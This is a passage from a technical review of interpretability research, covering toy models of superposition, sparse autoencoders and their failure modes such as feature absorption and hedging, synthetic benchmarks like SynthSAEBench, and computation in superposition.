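The other option is to store the features as opposites, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden value is x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. There are two outputs, and both features are active with probability p², so the cost is

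p²/3.

Storing both features gives a lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.031 from dropping a feature and about 0.003 from storing both. At p = 1, when both features are always active, storing both gives four times the loss of dropping one. As p falls, the loss from dropping a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to p, but the loss from superposition shrinks in proportion to p², because errors occur only when both features are active.

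Elhage and colleagues drew this comparison as a phase diagram. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, varied p from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each point. The diagram has three regions, in which the second feature is ignored, stored in superposition or given the dimension to itself. When the importances are unequal, features must be rarer for superposition to occur. If the second feature is r times as important as the first, for r up to 1, the same arithmetic gives superposition when p < 4r/(2 + 5r). With r = 0.1, the features must be active less than 16% of the time. The theoretical version of the diagram has sharp boundaries because the best arrangement changes abruptly where two loss curves cross.

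Training can produce other weights, so a trained network's boundaries need not match these exactly. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension, leaving out the bias. When features are common and both are important, he found another arrangement, in which both weights are about 1/√2 and have the same sign. The network then stores a mixture from which the features can't be separated. By the arithmetic above, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the network drops one feature and outputs its mean, but this arrangement needs no bias.

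### Twenty features in five dimensions

Larger networks behaved in the same way. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network always stored the five most important features. So did the ReLU network when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, superposition appeared first among the less important ones, which were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. When the features were very rare, all the stored features were in superposition, and many biases became negative. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

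The comparison is well designed because the ReLU runs differ only in how often the features are active. Including a linear network also tests the effect of the ReLU. The loss has no term that directly rewards superposition, so the result could have turned out differently.

### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues then used 30 dimensions and 400 independent features, all equally important and equally rare. Stored features have squared lengths near 1 and ignored ones near 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of stored features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports the same two clusters in toy models with 1,000 features, and uses weight decay to change the degree of superposition.

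Dividing the 30 dimensions by this total gives the average number of dimensions per feature. One might expect it to fall smoothly as features become rarer. Instead, it stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. To find out why, the researchers defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the denominator measures how many features, counting the feature itself, share its direction. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1/1 = 1. If two features of length 1 point in opposite directions, the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each has D = 1/2.

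In a regular pentagon in two dimensions, adjacent feature directions are 72 degrees apart. A feature's two neighbours contribute cos²(72°) ≈ 0.095 each, and the two features further away contribute cos²(144°) ≈ 0.655 each. Adding the feature's own 1 gives 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5, which is also each feature's share if two dimensions are divided equally between five features.

When Elhage and colleagues plotted D for every feature, the values clustered at 0, for ignored features, and at five fractions that each correspond to a regular arrangement: 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, which has eight corners in three dimensions). Several of these arrangements also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. The two problems are similar because, if the stored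 features all have length 1 and the biases are zero, only interference is left to minimise for inputs with one active feature, and interference depends on how the features are spread over the sphere.

Features in the 30-dimensional space form small, separate groups. Five features in three dimensions, for example, formed a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it. The triangle's features had D = 2/3 and the pair's had D = 1/2, rather than 3/5 for all five. Features in separate groups don't interfere with each other, which may help because errors get worse when many features interfere at once. Two of the researchers later noted that the pattern was often cleaner when more features shared the space and when training lasted longer.

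As differences between features grow, these shapes first distort and then give way to different ones. With five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best arrangement was a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common pushed the others away from it, and making it rarer let them move closer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the rare feature.

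### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent. Fur and ears tend to appear in the same pictures, while other features almost never coincide. Elhage and colleagues imitated this by creating some sets of features that were active only together and other sets in which only one feature could be active at a time.

With four features in two dimensions, features that occurred together ended up at right angles, and features that never occurred together ended up as opposites. This is expected, because interference between opposites matters only when both are active. When there wasn't enough room for right angles, as with three pairs in two dimensions, the features of each pair ended up side by side. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one after another, so that the network stored the sum of each pair's features and lost the difference between them, as PCA would.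 No pair merged when features were active up to about 5% of the time, and all three had merged by about 25%.

In a larger run, the network stored twenty features in ten dimensions. The features came in two sets of ten, and there was nearly no interference between features in the same set. If language models do the same, simple methods like PCA could work on a narrow range of inputs, such as texts about one subject. But Elhage and colleagues warn that this isn't enough to support claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for all its inputs.

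### Jumps during training

The researchers also tracked individual features in a network where all features ended up in opposite pairs. A feature's dimensionality stayed level, then jumped, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. In another run, with two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, the network first learned roughly what PCA would find, then rearranged its features in distinct steps, each visible in the loss.

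This led Elhage and colleagues to suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps, like the one that occurs when induction heads form. McGrath's calculation provides one possible explanation. For some settings, the loss has two separate minima, and a network might move from one to the other. However, sudden improvements don't require superposition, since Saxe and colleagues had found long plateaus followed by rapid improvement in linear networks, which never use superposition.

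### A link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network fail. Superposition gives an attacker an obvious way to create one. It makes the output for a feature, which would otherwise depend only on that feature, depend slightly on others too, and an attacker can change all of them a little at once.

Elhage and colleagues let attacks change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient-based searches for attacks worked badly because the outputs were usually zero, which left no gradient to follow. So they calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition appeared and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

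The formula for D suggests why the two curves match. Before the ReLU, the largest change that an attack of fixed size can make to feature i's output is proportional to the length of row i of WᵀW. For a feature of length 1, the row's squared length is Σ_j (W_i · W_j)², which equals 1/D_i. The largest squared change is therefore twice as big for a feature in an opposite pair as for one with its own dimension, and two and a half times as big for one in a pentagon.

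*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains why the negative biases that remove ordinary interference don't protect the network from attacks. The biases work as long as the total interference stays small, as it usually does when few features are active, but an attacker can choose an input that makes many small contributions add up. Training the toy network on attacks reduced superposition, but Elhage and colleagues needed attacks 80% as large as the input to remove it completely.

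They also noted that superposition could explain why attacks often transfer, meaning that an attack designed for one network also fools another. If correlations in the data determine which features interfere, networks trained on similar data should have similar weaknesses. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). Their toy network receives sparse evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and has to identify the class with the most evidence. Because the data are synthetic, they could recompute the correct class after every attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. With real images, researchers normally assume that a small change leaves the label correct.

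As they made the correlations in the data more constraining, separately trained networks arranged their features more similarly, and the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. They also used a formula to derive the best possible attack from the weights. Its cosine similarity to attacks found by a standard search, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This agreement is less impressive than the transfer result because the toy network is linear, so the formula would give the best attack even without superposition.

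Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers, mostly with a narrow layer inserted before the output, and found that successful attacks had the structure they predicted. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues, who hesitated to say how much superposition matters in practice because there are convincing explanations of adversarial vulnerability that don't involve it. The new experiments show that the mechanism can operate in a realistic classifier, but not what share of ordinary adversarial examples it causes.

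### Storing examples instead of features

The 2022 networks trained on an unlimited supply of fresh inputs, so memorising individual inputs would not have improved their performance. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) instead trained networks on limited datasets of different sizes. The inputs had 10,000 features, and the networks had two hidden dimensions. Each feature was active in one input out of a thousand, and every input was rescaled to the same length.

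When the network was trained on few examples, its feature directions showed no clear pattern, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. The network had treated each example as a feature and stored the examples in superposition. This makes sense because two examples never occur at the same time, and they rarely share active features because each has so few. With many examples, the network stored five of the real features as a pentagon and largely left out the other 9,995.

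Between the two regimes, the loss on new data rose before it fell. This is double descent, in which adding data or enlarging a network first makes it perform worse and then better. Marius Hobbhahn replicated the result in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, and also found it with fewer features and with other loss functions. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, reproduced the main pattern but not all the numbers. His test losses in the middle range reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original, and neither side could explain the difference. He also found that changing the weight decay did not affect when a network starts storing real features. Networks with two hidden dimensions started storing them once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, however rare the features were.

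The middle range worried the researchers because it looked like neither kind of superposition. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan re-examined it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) and found that much of the behaviour there arose because training had not reached the best solution. With better-chosen learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, when the solution with real features suddenly became better. Between about 1,000 and 500,000 examples, the best networks memorised clusters of similar examples. At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times, so Jermyn's figure of ten seems to describe when imperfect training finds the real features, rather than when storing them becomes the best solution. Researchers can misinterpret even a network with two hidden dimensions if they assume that training has found the optimum.

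### What the researchers expected to generalise

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons were likely to generalise to large models, and that the link to adversarial examples might too. They were much less sure about the jumps and the geometry, and wrote that some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true".

The evidence from real networks was indirect. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers have more polysemantic neurons. Those layers also respond to more complex things, which are probably rarer, so the toy model predicts more superposition there. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because they distinguish rare cases such as the word "die" in English and in German. Both observations fit the toy model, but researchers had made them before building it, so they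 are weaker evidence than a successful prediction of something unknown would have been. Nobody had measured how rare the features were, either.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the basic results, which makes a software error unlikely. But they were reproducing the toy model, so their success doesn't show whether the results hold in larger networks.

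### Which assumptions produce which results

Superposition in this model requires both the ReLU at the output and rare features. Redwood's researchers found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other nonlinear functions, so a threshold such as 4/7 is specific to this network. Differences in importance determine which features get their own dimension.

The polygons and other regular shapes appear in their pure form only when all features are equally important, equally rare and independent, which is surely false of language. The experiments with correlated features are more relevant to real models, although they too use artificially simple groups of features. The network also needs enough data to store features rather than individual training examples.

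The shortage of dimensions is also an assumption, because Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden layer fewer dimensions than there were features. Their model can show what training does when features outnumber dimensions, but not whether they do in a language model.

The hidden layer also has no ReLU, so rotating all its directions together leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged. Like the residual stream, the layer has no special axes, so it can't explain polysemantic neurons. When the researchers added a ReLU to the hidden layer, they saw single-feature neurons turn polysemantic as features became rarer. But reproducing the input doesn't require that ReLU, and when the hidden layer had a bias, training shifted the neurons into the range where the ReLU has no effect. The researchers therefore trained the network to compute the absolute value of each feature instead.

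## From the toy model to language models, 2022 to 2026: sparse autoencoders

The superposition network stored each feature as a direction, and its hidden vector was the sum of the directions of the active features. If a language model's activations have the same structure, a researcher who knew all the directions could tell which features are present in any text. Nobody knows the directions, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to learn them from a large collection of activations.

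The alternative is to train models without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain that they gave up on this approach because neurons stayed polysemantic even when they made activations sparser during training. This happened even in runs where only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition.

Their explanation is a toy model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features are equally common, exactly one is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly over the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors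 the polysemantic neuron, although there is no superposition. The argument depends on the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, and under squared error the polysemantic neuron may have no advantage.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE does the reverse of what the superposition network does. It expands a short vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. For an activation vector x, it computes

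f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i), and then x′ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i.

Here d_i is a direction of length 1, e_i is the set of weights that detects it, and b and c_i are biases. Researchers often call each i a latent, which distinguishes the units that the SAE has learned from the features that the network really represents. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ_i f_i.

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the vector, and the second penalises the total activation of the latents. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but a small change in an activation usually leaves that number the same, so it would give the training algorithm no information about which way to adjust the weights. The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise halve every f_i and double every d_i, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

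More powerful algorithms for the same problem already existed, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE, partly because it works on very large datasets and they worried that a stronger method might find features the model can't access. An SAE's encoder is a layer of neurons much like the model's own, so it should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition.

### Known features in synthetic data

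Three months after the superposition paper, Sharkey, Millidge and Braun tested the method on data whose true features they knew (*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, 2022). They chose 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as the features and gave the SAE only sums of a few features at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

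An SAE might rebuild the vectors well from the wrong directions, so the three researchers found the most similar learned direction for every true one and averaged the cosine similarities. With suitable settings, the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely. The penalty λ could vary by nearly a factor of ten, and the SAE could have up to eight times as many latents as features. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a 2023 replication named after the company where the three had worked, obtained the same results with new code.

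If the penalty was too small, the SAE reconstructed the vectors accurately but recovered the features' directions poorly. This is a problem for language models, where reconstruction error is easy to measure but the true features are unknown. Sharkey, Millidge and Braun therefore looked for other signs of success, such as agreement between SAEs of different sizes. There are many ways to learn the wrong directions but only one way to learn the right ones, so two SAEs that agree are probably both right.

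They then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model, where the signs differed from those in the synthetic data. SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different directions. With synthetic data, dead latents, which never activate, had appeared once an SAE was too large, but even the largest SAE trained on the language model had none. Taken at face value, this suggested that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number, because many people took it more seriously than the evidence justified. He strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

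### A one-layer language model

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons, unlike the attention-only transformers of 2021. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and analysed one with 4,096 latents in most detail.

One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Because the SAE learns from activations alone, it could have found a pattern in the text that the model never uses, but the effect on predictions is evidence against that. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of languages, so a study of single neurons would have missed the feature. A second transformer, trained from different random weights,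 yielded a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first latent.

The latent does not cover Arabic completely. It did not fire on the prefix "al-", but another latent did. Bricken and colleagues also admit that they chose their detailed examples for being easy to analyse.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) found no single measure of whether an SAE was good. It relied on reading examples, how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy models with known features, and it describes the toy models as crucial to early progress.

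### Larger models

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their latents were on average easier to interpret than neurons in an automated test, where one language model describes a latent and another tries to predict from the description when it fires. They concluded that superposition in language models can be resolved.

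SAEs then grew quickly. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Barez and colleagues report that many latents in large models are much more specific than neurons and that changing some of them affects the model's behaviour. Other teams have published SAEs for open models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, so researchers no longer have to train their own.

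Even when individual latents are good, together they don't describe a model completely. One test is to replace parts of the model with what the latents predict and see if it still works. Researchers used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of MLPs, to replace every MLP in an 18-layer transformer. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

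The sparsity penalty in early SAEs made latents activate less strongly than they should. A reader of the 2022 report worked out an example with one latent that has to reproduce the number 2. If λ = 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1.5. Later designs avoid this problem by controlling sparsity in other ways. A Top-k SAE sets all but the k most active latents to zero. A BatchTopK SAE does the same over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and leaves activations above it unchanged.

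### Feature absorption

Other failures come from sparsity itself. David Chanin, a researcher at University College London, and several co-authors studied two of them, absorption and hedging, in small synthetic setups. The arithmetic below is a simplified version of each.

Absorption affects features that form a hierarchy. Suppose a model has a direction p for "this word begins with S" and a perpendicular direction c for the word "short". The vector for "sand" is p, and the vector for "short" is p + c, because "short" also begins with S. An SAE with two latents can learn the correct directions, p and c. On "short", both latents then have activation 1, so the penalty is 2λ.

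The SAE can do better by learning the wrong directions:

1. The first latent keeps the direction p, but its detecting weights are p − c. On "sand" this gives 1. On "short" it gives (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent is silent.
2. The second latent has the direction (p + c)/√2, which points to both features at once. Its detecting weights are √2 c, so its activation is 0 on "sand" and √2 on "short".
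3. The SAE rebuilds both words perfectly, as before. On "short", however, only one latent is active, and the penalty is 1.41λ instead of 2λ.

Training thus rewards the SAE for moving part of the general feature into the specific one. A researcher who examines the first latent will see words beginning with S and will probably label it "begins with S". That label is wrong for "short", and perhaps for many other words that have their own latents. If someone used a similar latent to monitor a model for deception, it could miss the kinds of deception common enough to have their own latents.

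If c sometimes occurs without p in this example, the second latent wrongly adds p to the reconstruction, and this error discourages absorption. To find absorption in a language model, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise words beginning with S from the activations. They then look for words that the probe recognises but the latent for S misses, while some other latent points in the probe's direction.

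An SAE can make a similar saving when two features merely occur together. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that SAEs learned combinations of the true features, and largely continued to do so even when 75% of training inputs contained only one feature.

### Feature hedging

Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents. Suppose an image model has directions u for fur and v for ears, at right angles, and the SAE has only one latent, which fires whenever there is fur. Ears are present in half of the pictures with fur and in a tenth of the others. The SAE can't detect ears separately, so the best it can do is to output their average. Without fur, that is 0.1v, which the bias b can supply. With fur, it is u + 0.5v. The latent has to make up the difference, so its best direction is

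(u + 0.5v) − 0.1v = u + 0.4v.

This is 22 degrees away from the true direction for fur. If a fifth of all pictures contain fur, the tilt lowers the average squared error from about 0.148 to 0.122. The tilt depends entirely on the correlation between ears and fur. If ears were equally common with and without fur, the two averages would be the same and the latent would point straight at u. If ears were rarer with fur, the latent would tilt the other way.

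Giving the SAE a second latent for ears removes the pressure to hedge but does not prevent absorption, which arises when there are enough latents for the specific features. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and absorption from the sparsity penalty, so a change that reduces one may not reduce the other. For example, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the vector several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. The small group contains no latent for "short", so the general latent for S must fire on that word as well, which discourages absorption. But a small group is also a narrow SAE, so it is under the same pressure to hedge as the one above.

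### SynthSAEBench

Each of these setups has only a few features and isolates one problem. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these problems at a realistic size. Its standard dataset has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B (two billion parameters) would have similar overlap if it represented a billion features.

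The program generates each activation vector in four steps:

1. It decides which features are active. To do this, it draws a correlated random number for every feature and compares it with a threshold that depends on how common the feature is. The most common feature has a base probability of 40%, and the rarest 0.05%.
2. It gives every active feature a random strength.
3. It applies a hierarchy. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, at most one of the four can be active at a time, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
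4. It adds up the directions of the active features, about 34 on average, and a constant.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each. They used fewer latents than features because they believe SAEs trained on language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They then matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and treated it as a detector for that feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

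The best design in the study, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88, though an AI agent has since raised the score. Linear probes, trained on the same activations with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The labels give probes a large advantage, so SAEs can be expected to score lower. But the probes' score shows that a linear detector can extract the information from the activations. The SAEs fell short even though every feature in the data is a single direction, as the method assumes.

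SynthSAEBench indicates that SAEs would have trouble even if language models' features were single directions. This makes a common explanation for their disappointing results in language models, that the features may not be single directions, less convincing.

One of the five designs, the Matching Pursuit SAE, selects latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what is still missing from the reconstruction. It had the lowest reconstruction error but was poor at recovering features. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but its latents got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data. The researchers could not have shown this in a language model, because they needed to know the true features and control the amount of superposition.

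SynthSAEBench does well on most of the criteria for a toy model. It has ground truth and clear measures, and researchers can vary superposition, correlation and hierarchy separately. It also reproduces several patterns from language models, including the gap between SAEs and probes and the Matryoshka SAE's combination of good latents with poor reconstruction. However, no network produced the data, so the benchmark can show how SAEs behave on activations with this structure but not that training produces such activations.

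### Checking the benchmarks themselves

Researchers who compare SAEs on language models mostly use SAEBench, a collection of indirect tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of these tests by repeating them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking the scores of SAEs during training on Gemma-2-2B, and using SynthSAEBench to see which scores rise with true quality.

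Two of the tests did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the confusion disappears. Chanin built a perfect SAE out of the true features and ran a synthetic version of this test, which ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 latents instead of the usual 10, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. The other test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, removes the latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether recognition of the other classes gets worse. At its usual setting, its score was essentially uncorrelated with how well the SAE recovered the true directions.

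Evidence from a language model also supports the case against these tests, so the case doesn't rest only on synthetic data, which might be unfair to them. In Gemma-2-2B, with 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

The remaining tests are better but not very sensitive. In the synthetic data, nearly every trained SAE reached more than 99% accuracy on a test of recognising a feature from up to 16 latents, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable test used 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version. Two of the six tests need real text or a real model, so he couldn't check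 them against known features.

This makes it hard to say how much SAEs have improved since 2023. Many papers justify a new design by a small gain on tests like these, and some of the gains may be noise.

### Do the latents correspond to anything real?

In language models, too, simpler methods have often done better. Chanin cites a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when there was little data or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model, or adding the average difference between two sets of activations, steered its behaviour better than using SAE latents. A team at Google DeepMind reported similar results and gave SAE research a lower priority.

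These comparisons cover tasks where the researcher already knows the concept and can collect examples of it. SAEs might still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. A bigger worry for this use is evidence that the latents may not reflect what the model has learned.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to transformers with random weights. The usual measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. Part of the reason may be that the SAEs correctly find structure that comes from the text, since even a random transformer gives every token its own direction and there are far more tokens than dimensions. In that case, an interpretable latent is not, by itself, evidence of anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs with random features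 instead of random transformers, and found that they matched trained SAEs on automated interpretation, on recognising concepts and on editing the model's behaviour.

SAEs also vary from one training run to the next. In one study, runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their latents. Barez and colleagues write that common and clear latents tend to be stable and rare ones are not. If SAEs that agree are probably right, as the 2022 report argues, the low overlap is a bad sign for most of the latents.

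Some features don't fit the method because they have more than one dimension. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models place the days of the week on one circle and the months on another, and use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes four days after Friday. The modular addition networks use the same kind of representation. An SAE can give each day its own latent and reconstruct the activations well. But the seven latents alone don't show that the days form a circle, and one needs to know that to understand the calculation.

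Sharkey has a related doubt. He thinks SAEs probably find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, which may not be the units the network uses. He also thinks SAEs don't explain how features interact. Some researchers have since turned to parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations.

### Superposition and scaling laws

None of this is evidence against superposition, because SAEs fail to fully recover features even in SynthSAEBench, where the features are in superposition by construction. SAEs' successes are also weak evidence for superposition, since SAEs can find interpretable latents without it, as Barez and colleagues point out. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Huben and colleagues' claim to have resolved superposition therefore needs separate evidence that the models have it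 and that SAEs undo it.

The most quantitative evidence for the first claim doesn't use SAEs. As language models get larger, their loss falls along a regular curve known as a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al.) uses the 2022 toy model to explain this curve. When superposition is weak, the network stores only the most common features, and most of the loss comes from the features it ignores. How fast the loss falls as the network gets wider then depends on how common the ignored features are. When superposition is strong, the network stores nearly all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them.

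In that case, the toy model predicts that the loss from interference should halve whenever the width of the network doubles, for many different distributions of features. The squared cosine similarity of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, and the prediction follows if the loss is proportional to this. Liu and co-authors report that open language models are in the strong regime and that their loss falls roughly as one over their width. They also found the published scaling laws of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, consistent with the prediction.

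In 2022 the toy model lacked a test like this, in which a numerical prediction could have turned out wrong. The result is not conclusive. Wider language models usually also have more layers, so width may not be the cause, and scaling laws have other possible explanations. Liu and co-authors also treated tokens as the features in the language models. When a model has tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, the tokens' directions must overlap. That overlap does not show whether the model also stores a large number of more abstract features in superposition, which is the question that matters for SAEs.

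### Whether toy findings transfer

Neel Nanda has argued for studying toy language models, but he also criticizes how people use toy models. He has said that some researchers, especially those who came to the field through theoretical arguments, write detailed proposals for toy models without planning to check whether the same thing happens in a real language model. He considers this a serious mistake because real models are much messier than the theories.

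The usual reply is that a real model provides nothing to check an interpretation against. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) agree that this makes the success of SAEs difficult to measure. They propose evaluating SAEs on specific tasks, where researchers often know which concepts the model needs. Researchers can then use labels to compute a direction for each concept and compare the SAE with those directions. This brings the standard of comparison closer to real models, but only for tasks that people already understand fairly well.

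The history of SAEs supports Nanda's warning more than it supports general confidence in toy models. Sharkey, Millidge and Braun immediately checked a language model, and their synthetic results did not carry over. If they had published only the synthetic half, readers would have had good reason to think the problem was solved. They listed several possible reasons for the mismatch, including that their synthetic data had only twice as many features as dimensions, that real activations may contain noise, and that a real feature may not have one fixed direction.

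But it is hard to see how anyone could have explained absorption or hedging without knowing the true features. In a language model, a latent that doesn't activate on the word "short" could be a poor detector, or the researcher could have given it the wrong label. In the synthetic versions, where the true features are known, researchers can tell which is the case and predict when the failure should occur.

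Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly these are correlated, so they had to guess the settings of their benchmark. They suggest that researchers could generate synthetic data under several theories of how models represent things, train SAEs on each dataset, and see which theory makes the SAEs behave as they do on a real language model. Researchers could then use toy data to test both SAEs and theories about language models.

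## Computing more functions than there are neurons, 2022 to 2026

The superposition network of 2022 stores features and outputs them unchanged. The MLPs of a language model also have to compute new features from the ones they receive, such as whether two features are both present. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a layer with 50 neurons applies only 50 nonlinearities. If the inputs are sparse, the layer might still approximate more than 50 nonlinear functions by using the same neurons for functions that are rarely needed at the same time. Researchers call this computation in superposition. Knowing exactly what each neuron in such a layer responds to would not be enough to list the functions that the layer computes.

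### A network that avoided its own ReLU

Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their storage network:

h = ReLU(Wx), and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

This gives the hidden layer real neurons, so W shows directly which features each neuron responds to. Networks with 10 features and 5 neurons were hard to train, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. Some of these networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

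But storing features doesn't require this ReLU, and networks with hidden biases learned to bypass it. Without biases, a network with enough features could still bypass it by averaging over many of them. Elhage and colleagues considered this a significant weakness, because the network used its ReLU only when it couldn't bypass it.

They therefore chose a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each input. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The inputs now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had separate input and output weights. With 3 features and 6 neurons, it learned this solution.

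With 100 features and 40 neurons, the textbook solution covers only 20 features. The network used each neuron for a single feature when features were common, but when they were rare enough, it used neurons for several features and computed approximate absolute values for more than 20. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Such a neuron would seem to have a single meaning to someone who examined only its strongest activations, as researchers had also seen in language models.

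Elhage and colleagues worked out most of one network and found a trick they call asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron reads feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −½, and contributes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2:

- If a = 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds ½ × 2 = 1 to the output for a, which is correct, but 2 × 2 = 4 to the output for b, which should be 0.
- If b = −1, the activation is ½. It adds 2 × ½ = 1 to the output for b, which is correct, and only ½ × ½ = ¼ to the output for a.

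Almost all the interference now affects b. Another neuron removes it by strongly lowering the output for b whenever a is positive. This may push the output far below zero, but the final ReLU turns any negative number into 0.

The absolute-value network was early evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. But it is hard to say how much computation the network gains. Changing the sparsity also changes the difficulty of the task, so the network's losses at different levels of sparsity are not comparable.

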